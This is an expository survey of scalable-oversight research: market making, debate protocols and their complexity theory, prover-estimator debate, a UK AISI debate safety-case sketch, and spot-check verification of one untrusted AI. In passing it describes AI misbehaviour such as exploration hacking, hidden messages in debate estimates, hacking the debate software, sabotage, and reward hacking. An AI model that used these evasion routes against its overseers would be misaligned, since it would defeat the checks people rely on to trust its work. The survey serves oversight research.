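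Shah also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find wherever the small-group assumption fails and exploit it. Irving answered that a slightly wrong assumption doesn't necessarily give an AI unlimited room to exploit it. For example, engineers can prove that the rounding errors in some calculations stay within fixed bounds, however the inputs are chosen. Irving would need a similar bound on errors from the small-group assumption, but he doesn't have one.

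Irving replied to *Notes on Learning the Prior* that he couldn't see how people could understand a model's statistical knowledge without some simplifying assumption. He saw two remaining routes to safety. The probabilities that people can compute from small groups might be accurate enough to keep the errors within a safety margin. Or researchers might find a way to draw out what a model knows and restrict it to acting on the part people can understand. The year before, Barnes had said on a podcast that she knew of no version of imitative generalisation that seemed likely to work, although the direction seemed right to her.

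### Predicting what a judge will come to believe

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes another way to get the answer a better-informed human would give. One model, the predictor, learns to forecast what a person will believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the trader, supplies those arguments.

For a yes-or-no question, the predictor might first forecast a 40% chance that the person will eventually answer yes. The trader then writes whatever argument will move that forecast furthest. If the forecast rises to 70%, the trader may next find an objection that brings it back to 55%. They continue until the forecast settles or time runs out. The person then reads the arguments and answers the question. Training rewards the predictor for forecasts close to that answer, and the trader for how far each argument moves the forecast. Afterwards, the developers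 discard the trader and keep the predictor.

The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if something happens. Someone who could influence the outcome could profit by buying shares at 40 cents and then raising the probability to 70%. If the price stays steady when such people are present, that suggests they have no profitable way left to change the probability. In this method, arguments take the place of those attempts to influence the outcome.

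The trader must care only about its next move, because otherwise it could collect more reward by releasing its information a little at a time. Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage over debate, where each player has to plan through to the end of the debate but no further. He expects it to be easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than to check how far ahead it plans.

Market making uses a single AI only after training. The finished predictor resembles Kosoy's adviser, which can recommend the bicycle without writing out the case for the bus. But Kosoy's AI gets its view of people from a prior, while the predictor learns its view by practicing against another model, the trader, which is rewarded for upsetting the predictor's forecasts. Unlike in debate, the two models' rewards aren't exactly opposed, because the predictor is rewarded for accuracy, not for defeating the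 trader.

### What a settled forecast guarantees

If training works perfectly, once the predictor's forecast of what the person will conclude has settled, no further argument the trader can find would change it. Hubinger thinks this forecast could be better than the outcome of a debate because it accounts for every persuasive position, not just the two the debaters chose. The conclusion could still be false. He accepts that a person might find a false argument more convincing than the true ones, even after hearing every reply.

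Shah's main objection in the comments was that market making demands more of the person. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can only add two at a time. In a debate, one player states the total and the totals of the two halves. The other picks a half whose total is wrong, and after ten steps they reach a sum that the person can check. In market making, the person has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the trader would have to go through about a thousand additions. Shah compared market making to the complexity class NP, which contains problems whose answers are easy to check given a short proof, and debate to the larger class PSPACE.

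Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor's own forecasts for the two halves, so the person would only have to check that they add up to the total. If the predictor is right about short lists, the same argument makes it right about lists twice as long, and so on. Shah pointed out that this works only if each claim rests on simpler ones. A trader could defend 2 + 5 = 8 by quoting the forecast that 8 − 5 = 2, and defend that by quoting the forecast that 2 + 5 = 8. A person can prevent this in arithmetic by requiring the quoted forecasts to be about shorter lists, but for most questions people care about, it isn't clear what a simpler case would be.

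Shah also doubted that the forecasts would settle on the truth at all. Suppose a person estimates the number of heads among many tossed coins by counting the heads revealed so far and adding half the number of unrevealed coins. Each coin the trader reveals moves the estimate by half a head, so the trader keeps earning rewards by revealing coins at random. If the predictor gave the true total at the start and never changed its forecast, the trader would earn nothing. A trader that took this into account would avoid teaching the predictor the truth. Hubinger answered that the right kind of trader would treat the predictor as fixed and ignore its own influence on it. Shah asked how anyone would train such a trader, and Hubinger said it was still unclear whether his proposed checks would work.

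Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a version with existing language models. The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds, and they compared its last answer with its first on five sets of questions. The Qwen models gained between 6 and 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. Averages for the GPT and Llama models ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 5, and the largest open GPT model did worse than its first answer on four of the five sets. The experiment gives little evidence about Hubinger's proposal, because the predictor gave its own opinion instead of forecasting a person's, the experiment involved no training, and the test assumed good faith on both sides. Some of the gain may also have come from having more chances to think.

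*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the theory to any decision. Copies of one AI take turns offering information until adding more would not increase the next copy's expected reward. The person then looks back with all the information and rewards each copy for how much its contribution improved the decision, minus its cost.

They give an example of why the delay matters. A person thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening and will be scored on the accuracy of that forecast. An AI knows a striking fact that would raise the forecast to 40%, and some context that would bring it back to 20%. Using the standard logarithmic score, the person would at first value the fact alone at 0.31 and the fact with its context at only 0.04, so an AI rewarded for first impressions would leave out the context. Under the new scheme, a second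 copy of the AI could supply the context and receive a reward of 0.09. The first copy's contribution would then be worth −0.05, so it does better by giving the context itself.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh conclude that in equilibrium the first copy says something that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. As with a trained debater, users could then take the first answer alone, but it may not be the best one. Suppose the person is inclined towards the wrong option, and a low-cost piece of information would correct this. Another low-cost piece seems to refute the correction, and answering that refutation would cost 100. The first copy withholds the correction because defending it would cost too much, and the person chooses wrongly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the harm from such silence never exceeds the cost of defending the right answer, but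 they haven't yet done so.

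## The case for keeping two AIs in competition

In the replacement argument, Kosoy compares a protocol P, which uses several AIs, with a single AI Q, which does whatever it expects to turn out best for the person. A supporter of debate can accept every step of the argument and still prefer P, because nobody knows how to train an AI to have Q's goal. Competition may also let people check work they couldn't check if one untrusted AI had done it alone.

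### What each design assumes about an AI's goals

Debate needs each player to try to win, and training can reward this directly because every debate ends in a verdict. Q, however, has to care how things turn out by the person's own values, which nobody can score. Learning by teaching describes how an AI with that goal could find out what someone values, but not how the AI would come to have the goal.

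A good prior doesn't make up for a bad goal. An AI whose only goal was to get more people cycling would use an accurate prior to find the arguments most likely to persuade them. In a debate, a player that is indifferent to the person can still be useful, because it wins by exposing whatever is wrong with its opponent's advice. Irving and colleagues argue that this also applies to manipulation, since if Alice tries to manipulate the judge, Bob can win by pointing it out. They propose keeping each statement short, so that manipulation would take several statements and Bob would have time to object.

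Debate also relies on an assumption about the AIs' goals, though a weaker one, which is that they try to win. A debater with other aims might avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. This is a central worry in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), in which the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI trained by debate is safe. UK AISI thinks exploration hacking may be easier to rule out than bad goals in general, because a game has a score. Researchers can check whether a player could have scored higher, and they don't need to define or detect scheming to do so. No reliable test exists yet, but one suggestion is to train one debater, Bob, further while keeping the other, Alice, unchanged. If Alice's reward hardly falls,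 that is evidence that she wasn't holding back.

### How an opponent extends what a judge can settle

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, for example as its square. The time needed may grow exponentially. One such problem is counting the primes with up to n binary digits. A computer can test the numbers one after another and store only the running total, but each extra digit doubles how many numbers it has to test.

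Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast algorithm H that answers yes or no. If one AI proposes x and the judge checks it, together they can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which make up the class NP. If a second AI can reply with y, they can settle "is there an x that H accepts whatever the reply?" Further turns lead to questions of the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

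where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can take this form with a polynomial number of turns. Alice makes the ∃ moves and Bob the ∀ moves. If the true answer is yes, Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob does, and if it is no, Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice does. When both play optimally, the judge gets the right answer by running H once on the finished debate. The opponent is there to supply the ∀ moves. An AI that wanted x₀ accepted and also wrote the replies to it would write weak ones.

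Suppose a regulator wants to know how many of 100,000 medical reports describe harm caused by a certain drug. Each report takes a person five minutes to judge, so judging them all would take about four years of full-time work. Alice says the total is 4,212, and Bob says it is 4,198. They can repeatedly halve the range of reports in dispute by comparing their running totals at its midpoint, much as in the debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers. After 17 rounds only one report is left, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072, which is more than 100,000. Alice and Bob agree on the total before that report and disagree on the total after it, so the judge can tell who was wrong by spending five minutes reading it. This works whichever player is honest, as long as the honest one can predict how the judge would rule on every report.

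Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs one of the players to be truthful, which may not be realistic. If both players are wrong about the same report, the halving may never lead to it. But the rewards discourage this. Suppose Alice makes a false claim and Bob answers with a lie. Either Bob wins anyway, and the judge correctly rejects Alice's claim, or he loses and would have done better by being honest. Two liars who leave a false claim standing are therefore not at equilibrium. This argument holds only if Bob can find and carry out the honest strategy, and training leads him to it.

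Irving and colleagues tested the idea using a small program as the judge, which had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, the judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance. Because the comparison is with random pixels, it doesn't show how accurate the judge would have been if a single AI had chosen all six to help it.

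### Why the classical one-prover proof doesn't work with human judges

In theory, one AI can settle as wide a range of problems as two. IP is the class of problems that a classical interactive proof can settle, with one prover and a fast verifier that chooses its questions partly at random. By a theorem in complexity theory, IP = PSPACE.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic by writing true as 1 and false as 0, replacing "x and y" with xy, and replacing "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual answers for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. For x = 3 and y = 5, "and" gives 15 and "or" gives −7. The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random test will almost certainly expose a false claim.

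This fails when the computation includes human judgement. A person can say whether a report describes harm from a drug, but can't say what the answer would be if one of the facts in the report were 3 instead of true or false. Complexity theorists call such a source of answers an oracle, meaning that anyone can question it but nobody can look inside and rewrite it as a formula. A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone involved can consult an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE does not relativize. The debate result does, because the judge consults the oracle only about the finished debate, and a person could answer every question.

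UK AISI's alignment team concludes that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, and Chen and colleagues quote this as the motive for studying debate. The team offers it as a rule of thumb for human judges. The older methods may still work where a program can do the checking.

A single prover has no opponent to point out its errors. Suppose an AI claims that none of the 100,000 drug reports describes a death caused by the drug, and exactly one does. A person who checks 100 reports at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it, while an opponent can point to it directly. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for much the same reason, no relativizing system with one prover can work for every computation. But they show that one prover is enough when a few wrong answers wouldn't change the result.

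Relativization matters when somebody has to check an AI's claims. In Kosoy's scheme nobody checks Q's claims, because Q is supposed to be on the person's side already. Relativization therefore counts against Q only if its designers can't be sure of its goals and need to verify what it says.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE result gives both players unlimited computing power. If their power is limited and unequal, Alice may tell lies that Bob can't refute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate to deal with this. In the basic version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a task of T steps, the honest player does work proportional to T log T, and the judge asks a fixed number of questions however long the task is. The honest player wins even against an opponent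 with unlimited computing power, so it needs to be able to do the task but doesn't need to match its opponent's ability.

The theorem has several conditions:

- A person with enough time could check the whole argument step by step.
- The players can predict accurately how people would answer any question that comes up.
- The debate includes cross-examination, and the copies being questioned don't know what the others have said.
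- When people's answers vary, the conclusion must not depend too delicately on them. If every answer's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion may shift by less than Kδ, for some modest number K.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the last case with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges the estimate, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. Otherwise, Bob wins.

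The number of human answers needed grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is about 316 for a task of 100,000 steps. The theorem shows that the number of answers needn't grow with the length of the task, but it is still very large. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192d² log 100 answers about the disputed step, where d is 150K. That comes to about 20 million even for K = 1, so nobody could run the protocol as written with human raters.

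### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step gives up the main attraction of the halving game, in which the players expand only the part in dispute. But the halving game has its own weakness. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. Both players can run a quick test that shows she is wrong. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. He picks a range more or less at random, Alice divides it again, and she will almost certainly win.

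This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Matching the players' abilities doesn't solve it, because Alice can't find the factor either and doesn't need to. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that such arguments had arisen unprompted in earlier experiments, and propose a game in which a debater gains nothing by using them.

In the game, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate was, and she gets it only if she named the right direction.

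Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true but that they aren't all true, so he never has to accept her conclusion. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, which makes Bob's estimate wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to at most 1 point. Alice now has to show where Bob is wrong, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

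In exchange, some correct arguments no longer win. Alice's reasoning has to be stable, which means small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies are favourable, and two thirds are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be mistaken to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 studies out of 99 are favourable, a single mistake is enough, so ρ is 50. When Alice has no stable argument, she loses even if she is right, so the users get no answer instead of a wrong one.

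Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if her arguments are stable and she can answer every subclaim in them. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her reward low on average. At the resulting equilibrium, Alice answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time, provided that each of the two conditions on her arguments fails on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where d is the number of levels. This requirement is demanding, since with ρ = 4 and three levels, a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows each condition to fail on only about 4 questions in 100,000. The main theorem in an earlier version also had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.

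*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this for the same class of problems. Alice now says which subclaims are true, and Bob can either show that her argument is unstable, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to dispute. If she says that two thirds of the studies are favourable when most are not, at least a quarter of those she lists as favourable are not, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of hitting a false subclaim by picking at random. Over three levels his chance is at least 1 in 64, and about 300 repetitions raise his chance of succeeding at least once to 99%. Checking every branch would take nearly a million judgements if each level had 99 subclaims.

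Honesty is now each player's best strategy on every question, whatever the other player does. In the earlier game, Bob's strategy depended on Alice's, and the guarantee held only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as an oracle. Doing substantially better would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, which could take the form of a prior about people. Stability also helps the case for a single AI, since it is close to the condition under which Chen and colleagues can do without a second one.

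### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask in *Debate is efficient with your time* how many bits the judge has to read, counting both the question and the debate. They call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity. Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, and checks whether the output is correct for those inputs. Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For 100,000 gates, that is 17 + 3 = 20 bits. The 17 also appears in the halving game, because Bob has to single out one step in 100,000 there too.

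The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits, and letting the judge choose bits at random hardly reduces that number.

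They conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits to settle a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. Their own bound is slightly higher because it grows with the size of the circuit, but it is still only 43 bits for a trillion gates. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't apply to arguments whose flaw nobody can find. It also assumes that the judge reads each bit without error. Whether debates between real language models scale this way is an open question.

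### Winning honestly while pursuing something else

Opposed rewards make Bob object to anything that might change the verdict, but give him no reason to object to anything else. Suppose Alice defends a true claim that a medicine is safe. She could win with many sets of true evidence, but she always picks studies that make one manufacturer look good. The verdict is correct, but the judge ends up with a better opinion of that company's other products.

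Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse how a debater could send hidden messages in doubly-efficient debate. The protocol lets Alice's probability estimates be slightly off, so she can bias each one without losing, and these biases can carry information about something unrelated to the question. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also check whether her estimates err in the same direction over many rounds. This limits lasting bias of the kind they studied, but it doesn't stop every hidden message and it gives the judge more work.

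Debate is vulnerable to players pursuing a second purpose because it assumes little about their goals. An AI that really had Q's goal would have no second purpose.

The rewards may also stop being opposed. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice hacking the software that runs the debate so that both players win forever. They say Bob could win by reporting her, but he has that incentive only until the hack succeeds. Even two players with exactly opposite goals for the world outside the game may both favour releasing a document, if one expects it to do good and the other expects it to do harm. Copies of one model will usually have the same expectations, which is another reason to let a model debate itself.

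### What debate still needs

The UK AISI sketch imagines a company using an AI agent for its own research. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset. To argue that this is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. *Training has brought the players close to equilibrium.* This requires evidence against exploration hacking, and some reason to think that ordinary training methods can find the equilibrium in a realistic time.
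2. *Near equilibrium, the agent is almost always right.* This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and human judges without serious systematic errors. Random errors should average out over training. To be useful, the agent's arguments also have to be stable on most of the questions that matter.
3. *The error rate stays low once the agent is in use.* The company would keep training it through debates about its real work.
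4. *The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.* The sketch assumes that every error is as harmful as it could be, and argues that sabotage would take more errors than the agent could make before the reset. The company would also debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time.

Kosoy's single AI would also need the second claim's assumption about human judges. Instead of the first claim, its designers would have to show that the AI was trying to serve the person, and they would have no score to check this against.

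In prover-estimator debate, the kind the sketch refers to, a debater might also change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next. A judge who sees only the final subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination can catch such inconsistencies, but nobody has yet combined it with prover-estimator debate.

UK AISI says the argument isn't strong with current techniques. The argument also covers only settings where a few mistakes do little harm. Where a single bad action could be catastrophic, training the agent afterwards would be too late, and the company would need separate evidence that the agent wasn't just behaving well until it had a chance to take one.

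## Checking a single untrusted AI with few questions to a human

Debate guards against an untrusted AI by giving it an opponent, and Kosoy's scheme gives one AI the right prior and goal. In a third approach, which does neither, a verifier questions one AI that may be lying and checks small parts of its work at random. Chen and colleagues work out when this is enough.

The setup assumes that the verifier has a written procedure for reaching the answer but lacks the resources to carry it out. Some steps are ordinary computing, and others ask an oracle, such as a human judge, a question. For the 100,000 drug reports, the procedure is to ask a person whether each one describes harm and then count the yeses. The AI carries out the whole procedure, which in practice means predicting the person's answers, and announces a result. The verifier is a program that decides whether to accept the result,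 and it should ask the person as few questions as possible.

### Why one prover can't handle every task

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the number of harmful reports is odd or even. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a dishonest AI needs to lie about only one report, and it can choose which. If the answers follow no pattern, the verifier can't infer that one from the other 99,999. It would have to ask the person about nearly every report, and could then do the count without the AI.

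Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, prove the general result that Chen and colleagues cite as evidence against a one-prover system that works for every computation. The ROM is the random oracle model, in which an oracle gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer whenever that question is repeated.

Two debaters could settle the odd-or-even question by halving the range in dispute. For a single AI, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every task and every oracle. Chen and colleagues found two cases the theorem leaves open, one where the task can tolerate some wrong answers and one where the oracle's answers follow a simple formula.

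### Spot-checking when no single answer is decisive

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If ε is 1%, a dishonest AI has to falsify more than 1,000 of the 100,000 answers to change the result. Each random check then has a better than 1% chance of hitting a false answer, and the chance that 300 checks all miss is at most

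0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

So 300 checks catch the AI about 95% of the time and take the person 25 hours instead of about four years. But if a single false answer is enough to change the result, 300 checks find it only 0.3% of the time (300/100,000), and a 95% chance of finding it would require 95,000 checks.

Sampling the answers isn't enough by itself, because the AI could answer every question truthfully and then miscount, or answer an easier question than the one the procedure requires. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the AI's questions and answers as one long list. Once the list includes the human answers, the rest is ordinary computation, so the polynomial methods that fail for human judgement can be used again.

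The verifier uses an interactive proof of proximity, which reads only a few entries of a list and rejects if the list is far from every list that would support the claim. The verifier gets these entries from the AI and asks the person the same questions to see whether the answers match. It then uses an ordinary interactive proof to confirm that these are the questions the proof of proximity would have asked.

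An honest AI with a true claim always passes, so robustness matters only for catching false claims. Acceptance is informative even when the result is sensitive to small changes. Suppose the AI claims that at least 4,000 reports describe harm, and the verifier accepts after checking with ε at 1%. The true total is then very probably at least 3,000, because a lower total would have required more than 1,000 false answers. That is enough for a regulator who would act the same way at 3,000 as at 4,000, but not for one whose legal threshold is 4,000.

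### When one question depends on the answer to another

So far, the verifier could work out every question without consulting the person, but often it can't. Suppose the person first says which reports describe harm. The procedure then pairs those reports in order, the first with the second and the third with the fourth, and asks whether both reports in each pair describe the same kind of injury.

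Chen and colleagues first consider adding another proof of proximity for the earlier stage. The verifier picks some second-stage entries, and the AI proves that their questions follow from the first-stage list. But this shows only that the questions follow from some list close to the true one. Leaving out one early report shifts every later pair, so two nearly identical first-stage lists can produce almost entirely different second-stage questions. A dishonest AI can wait to see which entries the verifier picks, then choose the first-stage list that suits it best.

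To prevent this, the AI has to send a checksum of each list at the start, and every later proof must show that the lists match their checksums. For example, suppose the reports are numbered and the AI states the sum of the numbers of all the reports it marks as harmful. Leaving out report 7 lowers the sum by 7, and wrongly adding report 12 raises it by 12. Each single change gives a different sum, so at most one list within a single change of the true list matches the sum the AI stated. The AI can still lie, but it has to choose its lie before it sends the checksum.

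The actual checksums use Reed–Solomon codes, a standard tool for correcting errors in stored data, and they work for any number of changes up to a chosen limit. For 100,000 questions and ε at 1%, the published formula gives a checksum about two thirds as long as the full list. A program can easily process a checksum of this length, and the person never sees it.

### How many questions the person has to answer

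Chen and colleagues give four systems, which differ in the structure they need and in the kind of dishonest AI they can withstand.

| What the system needs | Which provers it withstands | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust task, no question depends on an earlier answer | Any | Proportional to σ/ε |
| Robust task with d stages of questions | Any | Roughly proportional to σd/ε |
| Robust task with any number of stages | Those with limited computing power | Proportional to 1/ε |
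| Oracle that follows a low-degree polynomial | Those with limited computing power | 1 |

Here σ sets the acceptable risk. A false claim gets through with probability at most 2^(−σ), which is less than one in 1,000 when σ = 10. Apart from logarithmic factors in the second system, the number of questions doesn't depend on the length of the task. Ten million reports need about as many questions as 100,000, if the result still holds with the same fraction of wrong answers.

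The third system relies on cryptography. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and a hash tree combines the hashes of all the entries in a list into a single hash. The AI sends this hash and proves that it has a matching list from which the procedure reaches the claimed result. The verifier waits for this proof before choosing 2/ε entries at random for the AI to reveal. For ε = 1% that is 200 entries, and a list with more than 1,000 false answers escapes detection at most 13% of the time. Repeating the check lowers this probability further.

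The AI could change its list after seeing which entries the verifier wants only if it found two lists with the same hash. Nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time with a good hash function, but an AI with unlimited computing power could search for them. The first two systems would withstand even that AI, because their guarantees don't depend on any problem being hard to solve. The third system needs fewer exchanges between the AI and the verifier, and no extra questions when a task has many stages. Its assumption that matching lists are hard to find is reasonable for most uses of cryptography, but it deserves more scrutiny when the AI being checked may be better at breaking codes than the people who chose the hash function.

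### Oracles that follow a polynomial

The fourth system works even if everything depends on a single answer, because it makes one lie show up almost everywhere. Suppose the oracle squares any number it receives, and the procedure asks it about 1, 2 and 3. The true answers are 1, 4 and 9, but the AI reports 1, 4 and 10. The verifier makes it commit to a polynomial of degree at most 2 that passes through its answers. The only one is

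1.5z² − 1.5z + 1,

which equals z² at z = 1 and z = 2 and nowhere else. The verifier now picks a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. If it picks 10, the AI's polynomial gives 136 and the oracle gives 100, which exposes the lie. Only 2 of the 1,000 numbers would have missed it.

In the full system, the AI commits to a polynomial G for its questions and a polynomial F for its answers. The verifier picks a random point u in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and asks the oracle one question to check that F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If the procedure has S steps and the oracle's polynomial has degree k, a false F can pass at no more than S × k points. With 100,000 steps, degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of missing a lie is at most about 3 in 10³².

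Chen and colleagues suggest using this for databases, since a standard formula can extend any database to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy has to compute it.

A person can't act as this oracle because a random point almost never corresponds to a real report. The classical one-prover proof fails with human judges for the same reason. A network trained to predict human judgements would return a number for almost any input, but it wouldn't normally be a low-degree polynomial. Even if it were, the check would only confirm that the AI's answers agree with the network, so reward hacking would still be possible. Chen and colleagues present the polynomial case as a first step towards oracles that a simple learned model could represent.

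### Whether tasks that rely on human judgement are robust

With human judges, the approach therefore depends on robustness. Chen and colleagues consider this a natural assumption because people make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much anyway. The assumption is reasonable for a survey, or for a research review in which most studies point the same way. It doesn't suit their paper's opening example, in which an AI writes a long legal contract and every passage has to be correct, because one bad clause can ruin a client. Nor does it suit a review of a large program for a single backdoor.

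They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well when people's mistakes are independent. If five people each err 10% of the time, their majority errs less than 1% of the time.

Voting does much less against a dishonest AI, which can concentrate its lies. Suppose a contract has 100,000 passages, one of them bad, and the procedure asks five people about each passage instead of one. To hide the bad passage, the AI now has to falsify three answers, a majority of the five, but there are 500,000 answers in total, so the false share falls from 0.001% to 0.0006%. Finding at least one false answer with 95% probability now takes about 316,000 random checks, up from 95,000. For voting to help with spot checks, one lie would have to force the AI into many others, as happens with polynomials.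 Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise redundancy so that their system can use it.

Voting also fails when people share a mistake. If everyone misreads the same 5% of passages, the majority will be wrong about all of them, however many people vote. Rephrasing the question may help if its wording caused the mistake, but not if people hold a false belief about the subject. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve the training signal. Such weighting would help with shared mistakes only if the people making them were less confident than those who got the answer right.

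In Chen and colleagues' theorems, a shared mistake isn't an error, because the oracle's answers are correct by definition. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving describes the same feature in the theory of debate. It starts from a laborious procedure that would give a safe answer if someone ran it in full, and the protocol only reduces the work. Irving requires that the human answers have "not too many errors in unknown places".

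A robust task can tolerate some of these errors, but they count toward the same limit as the AI's lies. Suppose a result stays correct with up to 1% of answers wrong, and people share mistakes on 0.6% of the questions. In the worst case, the AI can then overturn the correct result by falsifying just over 0.4% of the answers, and catching it 95% of the time takes about 750 checks instead of 300. If people's mistakes alone exceed 1%, the result may be wrong even when the AI is honest, and more checks won't reveal the error. An AI that wrote the contract could also have worded it to cause such mistakes.

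The verifier also needs a procedure that would give the right answer. For example, asking about each clause separately will miss a pair of individually harmless clauses that are ruinous in combination. Tasks that people don't know how to do are an open problem, according to Chen and colleagues, as is finding out which realistic tasks are robust.

### When the person carries out the checks

The plain-language summary by Chen and colleagues describes an AI interacting with a human, but in their proofs a program does the checking and the human only answers the program's questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions the AI directly and may make mistakes while checking. This resembles consultancy, except that the person accepts the AI's claim only after it passes enough checks with a known chance of exposing a falsehood.

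In the main example, an AI says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, for example that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap. In each round, the organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI answers.

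Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c a lower limit on the chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case a bungled check always passes, so a false claim gets through one round with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of believing a false claim. For a 5% risk, the required score is 20.

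When the claim is false, the score behaves like the money of a gambler whose bets are fair at best. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds however the AI adapts its answers. The person can also follow up on suspicious entries, as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check and the score takes this into account.

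A longer review is more likely to reject a true claim, because each round gives the AI another chance to answer badly and the person another chance to make a mistake. If the AI gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, a true claim is accepted after n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. But a short review may let false claims through. In one of the paper's numerical examples, only reviews of 2 to 11 rounds meet the targets for both accepting true claims and rejecting false ones.

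The schedule is poorly suited to random checks. With 100 requirements, a 90% chance of performing each check correctly and a 5% risk of accepting a flawed schedule, q̄ is 0.991 and the organiser needs 332 passes in a row. Even if the AI always answers well, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is 0.9³³², practically zero. Raising it to 90% would require an organiser who makes a mistake only about once in 2,800 checks. Checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. Random checks save work only if a false claim would fail many of them, which is robustness again, or if a mathematical technique spreads a single error across many checks.

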